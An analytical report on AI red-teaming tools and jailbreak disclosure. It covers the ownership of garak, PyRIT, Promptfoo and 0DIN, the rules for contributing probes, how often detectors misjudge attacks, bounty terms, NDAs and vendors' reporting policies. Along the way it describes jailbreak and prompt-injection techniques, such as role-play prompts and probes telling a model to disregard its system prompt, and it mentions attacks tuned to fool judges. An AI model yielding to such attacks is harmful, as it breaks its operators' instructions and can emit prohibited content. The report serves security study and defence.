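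Promptfoo began as a venture-funded start-up. Webster and D'Angelo, in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, name Insight Partners and Andreessen Horowitz among their investors and say the company had grown to 23 people. More than 350,000 developers had used the tool. PitchBook, a data company, valued Promptfoo at $119 million after a $22 million funding round in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy the company and build its technology into Frontier, a platform for AI agents that do office work. By November Promptfoo was part of OpenAI.

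| Tool | Owner in late 2026 | Licence | How the owner can benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Apache 2.0 | Supports its guardrail software and wider AI business |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | MIT | Tests its own models and supports its cloud service |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | MIT | Adds security testing to Frontier |
| 0DIN scanner | Mozilla | Apache 2.0 | Brings customers to the paid feed |

OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, a tool that companies use to compare OpenAI's models with those of its competitors, and recommended it as the replacement when it retired hosted Evals. Webster and D'Angelo promise that Promptfoo will stay open source and keep supporting many providers. The MIT licence gives the promise some backing, because anyone could fork the code (start a separate version from a copy) if OpenAI broke its promise, but a fork would not include whatever OpenAI runs on its own servers. According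 to Agent Security Index, the free edition covers up to 10,000 probes a month. The MIT licence contains no such limit, so the limit presumably applies to hosted services that the tool relies on. Neglect would be harder to spot than a broken promise, because OpenAI could keep every provider on the supported list and still write new attacks for its competitors' models first.

Independent alternatives are becoming scarcer. Agent Security Index lists six commercial red-teaming platforms, and larger companies have announced deals to buy three of them since November 2025. Zscaler was buying SPLX, Anaconda was buying Enkrypt AI, and CrowdStrike had agreed to buy Dreadnode. Government money supports at least one open tool, the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, but it is a general framework for evaluating models and doesn't replace a maintained supply of attacks.

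### What happened to Nessus, Snort, Metasploit and Sigma

Makers of network security tools had the same argument about upkeep twenty years ago. Renaud Deraison started Nessus, which scans computers for known weaknesses, in 1998 and released it under the GPL. He later co-founded Tenable, which paid for much of the work, while competitors sold scanning services and appliances built on Nessus. Early in 2005 Tenable began giving new tests to paying customers immediately and to free registered users a week later. That October Deraison told the project's mailing list that version 3 would be closed source, though still free to download. He complained that rivals were using the code to compete with Tenable and that almost nobody outside the company had helped improve the scanning engine.

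If Deraison was right, Tenable had few engine contributors to lose. Outsiders who cared about open code now had a reason to work elsewhere, and some forked the last GPL version as OpenVAS. They could reuse the old engine and the GPL-licensed tests, but they had to write new tests. A German company, Greenbone, eventually took on most of that work. It now offers a free community feed and a fuller paid one, a business model much like the one Tenable introduced in 2005.

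Snort checks network traffic against rules that describe signs of an attack. The company behind it, Sourcefire, kept the program under the GPL but in March 2005 put its researchers' new rules under a more restrictive licence. Subscribers get those rules immediately, and registered users get them free after a delay, now 30 days. Sourcefire objected to companies building its rules into their own products without paying, and the licence forbids this without a separate agreement.

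Community-written Snort rules remained available under the GPL with no delay. Outside authors could also send their rules to Bleeding Snort, a volunteer collection that later became Emerging Threats. Emerging Threats kept a free rule set but added a paid one, and the security company Proofpoint bought it in 2015. The licence change didn't lead to a major fork of the Snort program, which was still open source. Suricata, the main open-source rival, came several years later with a new engine.

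Metasploit, a framework for running working exploits, is the closest of these tools to an AI attack library, and its licence became more permissive. H. D. Moore and his fellow developers rewrote it for version 3, which they released in 2007 under their own licence. This licence let people use it freely but not sell it or build it into a commercial product, because the developers wanted to stop companies from repackaging their work. In November 2008 they dropped these restrictions and released version 3.2 under the BSD licence, which is about as permissive as MIT.

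Rapid7, a security company, bought Metasploit a year later. Rapid7 paid people to work on the free framework and sold commercial editions built on it. Outsiders have kept contributing exploits, but Rapid7 began funding the project so soon after the licence changed that it is hard to separate the effects of the two. No major fork followed. A company that wanted its own version could build one under the BSD licence without starting a rival project.

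Sigma rules describe suspicious entries in computer logs, in a format many security products can use. Vendors could copy the rules into paid products without crediting the volunteers who wrote them. Around 2020 the maintainers adopted the Detection Rule License, which allows copying and sale as freely as the MIT licence but requires anyone who shares a rule to keep its author's name. Version 1.1 also requires the name in alerts that the rule produces, so a vendor's customers can see who wrote it. Volunteers still contribute, and the collection has grown to more than 3,000 rules without a major fork. The attribution requirement doesn't appear to have driven people away, though the collection might have grown as much under another licence.

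The free riders in these disputes were mostly companies that resold or repackaged the work. Ordinary users who never contributed caused much less resentment, but Nessus and Snort made them wait too. Sigma's attribution rule targets resellers more precisely. VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, has instead required security companies to contribute before they can receive results. An AI attack library could easily adopt Sigma's rule by requiring scanners to name an attack's author in their reports. 0DIN already offers to name researchers, if they consent, in the evidence it prepares for auditors.

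The history of OpenVAS also suggests that the right to fork protects existing code better than it protects the supply of new attacks. If OpenAI closed future versions of Promptfoo, other developers could publish the existing code the same day, but they would need money to pay people to find new attacks and repair detectors every week.

### Who waits when release is delayed

A delay is easier to justify for an AI attack library than for Snort, even though 0DIN's confidential period is about four times as long as Snort's delay. 0DIN withholds the attack itself, which also keeps it from criminals while the developer works on a fix, whereas Snort withholds a defence, often against a weakness that is already public.

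How much free users lose depends on how quickly the developer acts. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak on 1 March. On the estimates above, Business users would get it around 18 April, Small Business users around 23 May and the public on 29 June. If the developer of a hosted model fixes the weakness on 10 April, every customer gets the fix, and neither Business nor Small Business users gain anything from early access. If the developer does nothing, Business users have ten weeks before public release to add a filter, limit what the model can do or switch to another model. Free users are exposed during those weeks without knowing it. If the model is open-weight, a fix in a new version doesn't reach copies that are already running.

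Small firms without a testing team are the most likely to be in the free group, and they are the firms Mozilla says it wants to help. 0DIN's early-access programme favours organisations with AI systems already in use over those still evaluating them. That may help limit leaks, since every early recipient could pass on a working attack. But a firm that wants to test its first chatbot before launch is a poor fit for the programme.

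Quick fixes also reduce the value of the free library. By the time an attack reaches the library, it may no longer work on the model where the researcher found it, though it may still work on others. A company that tests only with older attacks could see a low success rate and still be vulnerable to newer ones. 0DIN could show how much this matters by publishing each attack's success rate on the day of discovery and on day 120.

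Selling early access is a reasonable way to pay for upkeep as long as the sales don't delay publication. 0DIN's fixed waiting period helps because an attack is due to become public on the same day however many customers buy early access. A seller that could extend the period would have an incentive to do so, since its feed is worth most while the attacks are secret and still work. The permanent paywall around sample prompts is harder to defend on safety grounds, because the developer's time to respond has already run out and criminals can also buy subscriptions.

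0DIN could reduce the harm to free users by releasing some detection rules without delay, as Snort does with its community rules. For a severe attack that a developer has failed to fix, it could release a detection rule to everyone early and keep the full attack confidential. The rule would reveal something about the attack, since 0DIN's detection rules include keywords from the prompts they are meant to catch. If criminals are already using the attack, the benefit of early detection would usually outweigh that risk.

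## How attacks are submitted, checked and credited

Maintainers of open libraries need rules for what to accept because many of their attacks come from strangers. Those rules affect what a library contains, so a project that pays only for new attacks collects different material from one that archives the data behind academic papers.

### A new probe's route into garak

Suppose the tester with the marmalade probe wants to add it to garak. The first step is to check that the probe is in scope. Garak's contribution guide describes the tool as a security toolkit, not one for content safety or bias. A probe that only got a model to swear would probably be out of scope, but the marmalade probe gets a model to break its operator's instructions, which is a security problem.

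The probe must also be novel, demonstrated and substantial, according to garak's *Writing a Probe*. The maintainers check novelty by comparing it with existing probes. To demonstrate it, the tester needs a research article or an experiment in which the probe gets past some model's defences where nothing else did. To be substantial, it needs a varied set of prompts, with 30 as a reasonable minimum, because a percentage from one prompt means little. The marmalade probe meets that minimum with 40 wordings. It is more likely to fall short on novelty, since garak already has several role-play probes.

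The tester then copies the repository, writes the probe as a short piece of Python and fills in the fields that describe it.

| Field | Purpose | Marmalade probe |
|---|---|---|
| `doc_uri` | Link to a source: ideally a paper, otherwise a blog or social media post | The tester's blog post |
| `tags` | Codes from shared taxonomies of AI weaknesses | Codes for jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| `goal` | What the probe tries to do | "Disregard the system prompt" |
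| `intent` | Code for the unwanted behaviour | Ignoring instructions |
| `primary_detector` | The detector that judges the replies | The check for "marmalade" |
| `active` | Whether a default scan includes the probe | No |

The detector needs some work because it counts some refusals as successes. The maintainers also want contributors to name a probe after its technique and keep the payload separate. A newer type of probe runs one technique with whichever payloads the user selects.

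The `active` field determines whether a probe runs in the default scan. At five replies per prompt, an active marmalade probe would add 200 requests to every default scan, which would take more time and increase users' model fees. But many users only run the default scan, so they would never see the results of an inactive probe. The maintainers also rank garak's probes by importance in a tier list. Tier 1 has the probes of most concern for security, while tier 9 has duplicated, deprecated, fluctuating and non-adversarial ones.

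The tester must write tests for the new code, and all of garak's tests must pass before a maintainer can merge it. These tests check that the probe runs and has documentation, but not that the attack works. Reviewers rely on the cited paper or experiment for that. The guide suggests a trial run on Llama 2, a 2023 model that the maintainers consider notoriously hard to manipulate.

Finally, the tester signs the commit (the saved change) and opens a pull request, a request for the maintainers to merge it. The tester should explain there what the probe adds and where any borrowed material came from. The maintainers review almost all requests, though a reviewer may read code without running it. When garak's creator, Leon Derczynski, proposed a new summary score under his GitHub name (leondz (2025), in *reporting*), one reviewer liked the logic but hadn't tried the code. Others suggested edits,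 and Derczynski merged the change five months after opening the request.

The project then permanently lists the tester's name in its credits. This rewards the person who packaged the attack, who may not have invented it. Inventors are usually mentioned in the documentation or the linked source. A few get more credit. Riley Goodside's attacks, for example, have their own module in NVIDIA's published probe list.

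### What the sign-off certifies

A sign-off is a line in the commit message with the contributor's name and email address. By adding it, the contributor makes the statement in the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)*. Linux developers introduced this text after a company, SCO Group, claimed in the early 2000s that Linux contained its code. The contributor certifies that at least one of these is true:

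- They created the work, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- They built on earlier work whose open-source licence allows this.
- Someone who made the same certification gave them the work, and they have not changed it.

A prompt copied from a forum rarely fits any of them. The contributor didn't write it, the post probably has no open-source licence, and its author hasn't certified anything. Editing the prompt doesn't help, because the contributor still needs the right to submit the copied part. If copyright doesn't cover the prompt, the contributor doesn't need permission, but few contributors could judge whether it does.

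In November 2024, garak's contribution rules were stricter than the certificate and required contributors to have "authored 100% of the content". Taken literally, that would exclude much of garak's existing content, which includes a subset of a published dataset of toxic prompts and several versions of DAN, a role-play jailbreak that spread through online forums. The request to explain where borrowed material came from is more realistic.

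The certificate is not a licence, so a contributor who had no right to submit a prompt doesn't gain one by signing. The signature does record who vouched for the prompt, which helps NVIDIA if the author complains. A careful contributor can ask the forum author to sign, or write a new prompt that uses the same technique. The new prompt needs its own experiments, because small changes in wording can determine whether a jailbreak works.

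Contributors also agree that the record of their contribution, including their name and email address, will stay public indefinitely. That may put off people who publish jailbreaks under a pseudonym, or who fear that a model provider will close their account.

### Moving targets

Garak's maintainers describe it as "focused on discovery rather than benchmarking" and say they are comfortable with "moving targets". This approach suits users looking for new weaknesses but makes scores from different versions hard to compare.

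The summary score is a good example. As garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains, the tool grades a model on each probe from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). It then calculates H₁, the harmonic mean of the grades in tier 1, and H₂, the same for tier 2. A harmonic mean gives low grades extra weight. The final score is

(2H₁ + H₂) / 3

Suppose a model gets 4, 4 and 5 in tier 1, and 3 and 4 in tier 2. H₁ is 4.29 and H₂ is 3.43, so its overall score is 4.0. The next version of garak adds a tier 1 probe on which the model gets a 1. H₁ falls to 2.35 and the overall score to 2.7, even though the model is the same. A real scan has more probes, so one addition would have a smaller effect, but the maintainers expect scores to get worse as versions advance. They tell users to compare scores only if they come from the same version and configuration.

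Scores can also change when the detectors, or the outside services they use, change. Each grade depends partly on how the model compares with a reference set of other models, so a model's grade can fall when the set is updated with models that score better. According to garak's *Calibration*, the maintainers want recent models in this set but recognise that frequent updates make runs harder to compare.

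Garak's maintainers say in its *FAQ* that the results aren't scientifically valid, since different probes don't share a scale. A company can keep using an old version of garak to track its own progress and run the latest one to find new problems. It would need to plan for this, because NVIDIA released three versions between May and September 2026.

### What 0DIN pays for

0DIN's bug bounty terms, updated in October, require an attack to be original, unpublished and effective against the latest available generation of a commonly used model, so an attack that works only on Llama 2 does not qualify (0DIN, 2026).

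Researchers can start with an outline that names the affected models. 0DIN tells them within three business days whether the attack is in scope and what reward it might earn. Researchers who go ahead submit the full details and keep them confidential while staff try to validate the attack, normally within two weeks. Rewards range from $500 to $15,000, at 0DIN's discretion.

| Severity | Usual maximum | Example that starts at this level |
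|---|---|---|
| Low | $500 | Extracting the prompts that someone else gave a model |
| Medium | $2,500 | Escaping the limits on code that a model runs |
| High | $5,000 | Reliably inserting misleading data into what a model reads or writes |
| Severe | $15,000 | Extracting enough of a closed model to copy it |

An ordinary jailbreak starts somewhere from low to high, so most will earn $5,000 or less.

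Several researchers may find the same weakness soon after a model launch. If its severity is medium or higher, the first researcher to report it splits the bounty with any others who report it within seven days. Two equally good reports of a $2,500 attack would earn $1,250 each. If one report is better, the researchers split the amount that the weaker one merited, and the author of the better one gets a supplement. Sharing the money gives researchers less reason to rush out a poor report.

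For low-severity attacks, 0DIN pays the full bounty to the first researcher to report the attack, 50% to the second and 20% to the third. Later researchers get only credit. Three people who report the same $500 attack therefore receive $850 in total. Unlike the rule for serious attacks, this gives friends a reason to share a minor attack so that each can submit it. 0DIN requires government photo identification before it pays anyone, which would make it hard for one person to collect under three names but wouldn't stop three friends from each collecting.

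Researchers can still stay anonymous in public, unlike contributors who sign garak commits under their own names. 0DIN also excludes anyone who works for Mozilla or for the company whose product they are reporting on, and anyone responsible for the weakness. Otherwise an employee could create a weakness and sell it. Garak's contribution guide has no comparable rule.

Payment attracts bad reports as well as good ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, writes on his blog (daniel.haxx.se) that a run of worthless AI-written reports led to the closure of curl's bug bounty. Since about March 2026 he has instead faced "high quality chaos", with good reports that also take time to check. Thal (2026) reports in *JEF Framework Expansion* that 0DIN receives hundreds of submissions a month. Its staff can reject some of them at the outline stage without running anything.

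The bounty pays researchers for new attacks but not for retesting old ones on newer models. Users also need those retests, because an old weakness can return after an update.

### What JailbreakBench archives

Academic researchers often struggle to repeat each other's results. *Position* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in safety evaluations, attributes this to unstandardised and poorly reported settings, such as the template that formats a conversation. Researchers have to rebuild an earlier team's exact set-up to compare results fairly.

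JailbreakBench is meant to reduce this work. Chao and colleagues accept any jailbreaking attack and ask for its prompts, the models' replies, its settings and the kind of model access it needed. They suggest including prompts for Vicuna and Llama 2 so that the attack can be compared directly with earlier ones. Anyone can also download these two models and repeat a test on the same version, whereas companies keep changing their hosted models. After the archive's release, the success rate of one set of prompts on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. 0DIN would have no reason to buy those prompts now, but researchers can still use them to check the original findings on the older open models.

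Chao and colleagues do not let submitters use the benchmark's own judge to develop attacks, because the resulting prompts could fool the judge instead of the model. The organisers can also check entries by hand and flag those with many false successes.

Informal collections have no such checks. Attention is the main reward, and a striking prompt can make its author's reputation before anyone measures how often it works.

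| Library | What a submitter needs | Reward | What the rules favour | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Evidence that the probe works, about 30 prompts, passing tests | Permanent credit | Novelty and breadth | Single prompts, authors who won't sign |
| 0DIN | An unpublished attack on a current model | Money, optional credit | Novelty | Known attacks that still work |
| JailbreakBench | Prompts, replies and settings | A place in the archive and leaderboard | Reproducibility | Attacks on the newest models |
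| Informal collections | Often nothing | Attention | Publicity | Attacks that are slow or hard to explain |

### Wrong verdicts

Submission rules do little good if the detector misjudges which attacks succeeded. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and collected about 23,000 prompts and replies. They scored every reply twice, once with garak's default detectors and once with a language model asked to judge success. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six.

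The researchers then used another language model, GPT-5.2, as a referee for those 22 categories. The default detectors agreed with it 72% of the time and the language-model judge 89%. The default detectors agreed least often on probes that try to make a model support false claims (2% of replies), and they agreed on 21% of replies to requests to write malware.

These accuracy figures depend on a referee that may share some of the other language model's tendencies. The first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with the referee on 93% of them. Referee errors could account for a gap of a few points, but not for a score of 2%. Some of the disagreement also comes from different definitions of success. As garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains, the DAN detector checks for a marker that the model has adopted the role, so it can miss a harmful reply that lacks the marker.

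Erez and colleagues estimate that a category's reported success rate could be up to 33 percentage points higher or lower, depending on the judge. That is a worst case, in which every disagreement pushes the rate the same way.

Replacing the default detectors with a language-model judge in every category added $5.25 to the cost of a scan, though the default detectors did better in four of the 22. Replacing only the few worst detectors raised overall accuracy from 72% to 82% and cost 15 cents, so it is an obvious first step.

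False alarms distort the measured success rate most when few attacks succeed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the detector catches 90% of successes but also flags 10% of failures. It will report 116 successes, of which 18 are real and 98 are false, so the measured rate will be 11.6% instead of 2%. Garak can account for such errors in its confidence intervals, but only for detectors whose accuracy someone has measured. For other detectors, the calculation assumes perfect accuracy, according to garak's *Reporting*.

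Chao and colleagues compared automated judges. Three experts labelled 200 jailbreak prompts and replies, and the team added 100 harmless examples. A rule-based detector matched the labels on 56% of the full set, while Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 both exceeded 90%. The team chose Llama because it is open-weight, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time.

### One score for several tools

0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework is meant to let different tools score replies the same way. Thal lists seven scoring modules, which cover two illegal drugs, a nerve agent, anthrax, misuse of gene editing and two forms of copying copyrighted material. Each module scores a reply from 0 to 100 according to how much prohibited content the reply contains, so one that only mentions an ingredient should score lower than one with full instructions. 0DIN combines this score with measures of how widely an attack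 works and how easily someone can redirect it to other topics, and gives the attack a final score from 0 to 10.

The framework works with garak and PyRIT. Users of either tool can apply 0DIN's scoring and run six attacks that 0DIN has already disclosed from the bounty programme. If two teams test the same model with different scanners, a shared detector removes one reason for their results to differ, but they still need the same prompts, settings and framework version.

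So far the common score covers only a small part of what the scanners test. None of the seven modules would detect a prompt injection that made an AI assistant leak a customer's emails. Thal gives no figures for how often the scores match human judgement, so two teams could agree and both be wrong. 0DIN also lets its researchers test prompts directly against the scoring modules. This makes it easier to tune an attack to the judge, which JailbreakBench's ban is meant to prevent.

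Publishing a detector limits how precise its scoring can be. A detector that could grade nerve agent instructions in detail would have to contain information about correct instructions. For the most dangerous topics, the public detector should therefore stay fairly crude, and a trusted group can hold a more precise one.

### Duplicates, hostile code and illegal material

Duplicate attacks are not always obvious. Thal reports that attackers reuse one technique for drugs, weapons and other subjects. If 0DIN treated each new payload as a new attack, it could pay many times for one discovery. Garak separates technique from payload, which helps identify these duplicates, but two differently worded prompts can still exploit the same weakness. If a single fix stops both, maintainers have a good reason to merge the entries.

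Hostile contributions are a more serious danger, because a probe is a program that runs on the tester's computer, often with access to paid model accounts. Someone could hide code in it to steal the account keys. Automated tests might not catch this, so garak depends on its reviewers, who say they find it hard to merge code they don't understand or that does unusual things. 0DIN distributes its garak and PyRIT plug-ins itself to avoid waiting for those projects' reviews. Users get new attacks sooner but have to rely on 0DIN's checks.

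A contributor could submit a detector that overlooks failures by one company's models. The code might look harmless, so maintainers should also run new detectors on labelled replies from several companies' models.

Some material is illegal to hold even for research. Sexual images of children are the clearest case, and British law also bans possessing information useful to a terrorist unless the holder has a reasonable excuse. A model's replies are often a bigger legal risk than the prompts, because a successful attack produces what the safeguards were meant to block. JailbreakBench archives replies, and garak saves them in a report for the user.

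Maintainers can avoid much of this risk by testing with harmless stand-ins, such as the banned word "marmalade". But a model may be much harder to attack on a dangerous subject than on a banned word, so success with the stand-in doesn't prove that the technique would work on the real request. Garak lets a multi-payload probe's author block certain payloads. For other sensitive subjects, a maintainer could keep the verdict and delete the model's reply, though nobody could then check the verdict.

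## When an attack may be made public

Garak's contributors must link each probe to a source, so an attack is usually public before it reaches the library. The person who found the attack decides when to publish it, unless they have given up that choice in return for a bounty. Bounty terms therefore affect what public libraries contain, but library maintainers rarely have a say in those terms.

### From immediate publication to permanent secrecy

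Some finders, including Pliny and other hobbyists, post an attack as soon as it works. Defenders can test with it that day, but criminals can also use it before the developer has had time to prepare. People who find flaws in ordinary software more often use coordinated disclosure, telling the affected developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. An agreed deadline lets the finder publish even if the developer has done nothing, whereas a developer can keep an attack secret by failing to fix it if publication has to wait for a fix. A finder can also promise never to publish.

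Suppose researchers find three jailbreaks, A, B and C, in one hosted model on the same day. The developer fixes A after 14 days and B after 200 days, and never fixes C.

| Publication rule | A becomes public | B becomes public | C becomes public | Library entries that still work after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 0 | Day 0 | Day 0 | 1 of 3 |
| After a fix, or on day 120 at the latest | Day 14 | Day 120 | Day 120 | 1 of 3 |
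| Only after a fix | Day 14 | Day 200 | Never | 0 of 2 |
| Never | Never | Never | Never | No entries |

If publication has to wait for a fix, a tester who runs the library against this model a year later will find nothing that works. The model is as vulnerable as it would be under the other rules, but the library lacks the one attack that would show this. A library that receives only fixed attacks will tend to make the models it covers look safer than they are.

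The 120-day deadline puts users at risk, because criminals can use jailbreak B for 80 days before the fix arrives, and jailbreak C for as long as the model stays in service. Immediate publication would be worse, since B would be public and working for 200 days. The main argument for a deadline is that it should make developers work faster, but this does not help with jailbreak C if nobody knows how to fix it.

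A finder can also describe an attack in general terms and withhold the prompts. The public then learns that a weakness exists, but nobody can run the library's entry. Publishing the prompts with a harmless payload would make the entry usable but would also reveal the technique.

### 0DIN's terms for models and applications

Under the bounty terms that 0DIN last updated on 2 October 2026, the vendor of an application gets up to 120 days to fix a flaw before 0DIN publishes it. If 0DIN cannot reach the vendor after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days. The terms set no deadline for flaws in models, which 0DIN publishes once it decides, "in our sole discretion", that they no longer materially affect mainstream models.

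One reason to treat the two differently is that an application vendor can often limit the damage from a prompt injection by changing what its software lets the model do, while a model developer may not know how to stop a jailbreak. But a jailbreak that resists every fix may never enter 0DIN's public corpus. The word "mainstream" also leaves room for judgment. An attack that has stopped working on the largest companies' latest models may still work on an older open-weight model that a small firm runs, so publishing it would expose that firm.

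These terms are hard to reconcile with the 119 days of confidentiality that 0DIN describes for the attacks in its scanner, because they let 0DIN withhold a model attack for longer while it sells early access. A fixed limit on confidentiality, with exceptions for the most dangerous attacks, would remove any commercial incentive to delay publication.

Researchers who sign a contract with 0DIN must also stay silent until the public disclosure date, which may never come if nobody mitigates the model flaw. 0DIN contacts the vendor only after the researcher has signed, and begins by sending an overview. The vendor has to opt in to receive the full report, so a vendor that doesn't respond could know less about the attack than 0DIN's paying customers.

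### Bounties for the most dangerous jailbreaks

Developers impose stricter terms for jailbreaks that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. Participants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering all prompts, replies, findings and communications. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had the same confidentiality rule and used five biology questions. OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme in July 2026 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Accepted applicants still sign an NDA, and the announcement gives no end date for it.

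Anthropic runs a similar invitation-only bounty, which offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could enable misuse related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that participants may not disclose any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent.

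Private bounties can draw attacks away from public libraries. OpenAI's top reward, for a universal biological jailbreak, is ten times 0DIN's usual maximum of $5,000 for a high-severity flaw, although such a jailbreak is probably much harder to find. A researcher who reports an attack under OpenAI's NDA cannot then submit it to 0DIN, because the NDA covers the prompts and 0DIN accepts only attacks that nobody has reported.

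Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is far more open, though it pays nothing. It began in June with Anthropic's announcement *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which invited researchers to report jailbreaks in its Fable 5 model through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

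Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. This gave the company a strong reason to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks well. The risks also differ, because defenders can patch software against an attack that a jailbroken model helped to write, but they can't quickly protect a population exposed to a new pathogen. Anthropic notes that the security community has long considered responsible publication of software flaws a net benefit.

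Both companies also have public bounties, but neither accepts ordinary jailbreaks. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty that covers prompt injections which reliably hijack a user's AI agent. OpenAI reserves jailbreaks for occasional private campaigns. In May, Anthropic published rules for its security bounty that exclude jailbreaks and give an email address for reporting them. For flaws the bounty covers, researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish.

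| Programme | What it covers | When a finder may publish | May the finder tell other developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bio bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | No public end date for the NDA | Unclear |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | After coordinating the timing | Yes |
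| Anthropic's security bounty | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | After written confirmation | Yes, if they find similar flaws there |

When Anthropic finds a flaw in another organisation's software, it aims to share the details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity, and after 45 days if it is less severe, unless it has a compelling security reason to do otherwise. Jailbreaks are usually harder to fix than software flaws, so these deadlines might not suit publishing a biological jailbreak, but they would suit a report that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic had fixed it.

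### How many companies accept jailbreak reports

Most companies that sell AI products have no jailbreak bounty, and many have no channel for reporting flaws of any kind. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies from the product lists of the market research firm Gartner. They checked company websites, bug bounty platforms and search engines, and found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%). They may have missed a few channels, but an outsider with an urgent report could easily miss them too.

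Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among the 168 that had a policy or some other channel, the share was 29%. Companies that develop models did better than the rest. About half of them mentioned AI flaws, and only 8% had no channel.

The study's figures for particular kinds of flaw are based on far fewer policies, because the researchers counted only those that explicitly placed a given kind of flaw in or out of scope.

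| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| False statements by the model ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 27% for jailbreaks therefore means three policies out of 11. If one more policy had mentioned jailbreaks and accepted them, the figure would have been 33%. The other 253 companies' policies don't mention jailbreaks, so we can't conclude that those companies reject them. Companies sometimes accept flaws that their policies omit. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy does not mention AI.

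Even so, the difference in how companies treat jailbreaks and data-access flaws is too large to dismiss. Piao and colleagues found that companies reliably accept reports of AI flaws that break a familiar security rule, such as keeping one customer's data from another. They are much less willing to accept reports of a flaw whose only effect is that the model writes something it shouldn't. Prompt injection falls between the two because it can have either effect.

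Many finders also get no guidance on when they may publish. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 56% had disclosure guidelines, compared with half of those that didn't. In total, about 87 of the 264 companies, or a third, had such guidelines. The data end in August 2025, before Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak programme and OpenAI its public safety bounty, so the largest developers' current policies are somewhat better than these figures suggest.

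### Why Google excludes jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues quote two reasons Google has given for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty: a jailbreak affects only the "user's own session", and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

Google's first reason would justify excluding most jailbreaks, such as one that makes a chatbot swear, because they affect nobody but the user. It wouldn't cover the few that could help someone kill people, for example by providing instructions for a weapon, since the victims would be outside the session.

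The second reason is partly right. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, but a developer can still stop a particular technique. After Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier by the end of the month. It blocked their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

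Bounties for jailbreaks also pose a practical problem, because a company has to check every report and most jailbreaks do little harm. OpenAI gives the examples of a model that uses rude language or repeats information anyone could find with a search engine. Excluding such cases from a paid programme makes sense, but a company can still accept universal jailbreaks in a few dangerous domains, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

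Google instead points people to the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither had anywhere to explain how a jailbreak worked, and Google did not promise to act on reports made through either. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, takes reports of model problems by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

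Someone who reports a jailbreak and gets no response has usually not signed an NDA that would stop them from publishing. They also have no agreed delay to wait out and no sign that a fix is coming. A company that ignores jailbreak reports may therefore see more jailbreaks published than one that responds.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies do not answer reports for fear of being sued, because a record of the report could later help a victim prove negligence. This is possible, but they give no example of a company doing so. A company might also fail to answer because it has too few staff to handle reports, and outsiders could not tell which was the reason.

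### The dispute over secrecy

Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety training programme, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. Both report jailbreaks as part of their work, so they have experience with these terms and an interest in changing them.

Critics object most strongly to secrecy without an end date. In the older practice in software security, someone who found a flaw kept quiet for a few months while the vendor worked on a fix, but could warn others who were affected. The AI companies' NDAs may require silence even after the fix. The public then has to rely on the developer to learn how often universal jailbreaks turn up and how long they last, and the developer has an incentive not to publicize its failures.

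A second objection is that one company's NDA may prevent the finder of a jailbreak from telling other companies whose models it also works on. Those companies' users would then remain exposed to an attack that a rival already knows about. It is unclear whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements prevent such warnings. A similar dispute involved the companies using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for software flaws. Quartz (2026) reported that the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer wanted no contract to stop an organisation from warning others about urgent cyber risks.

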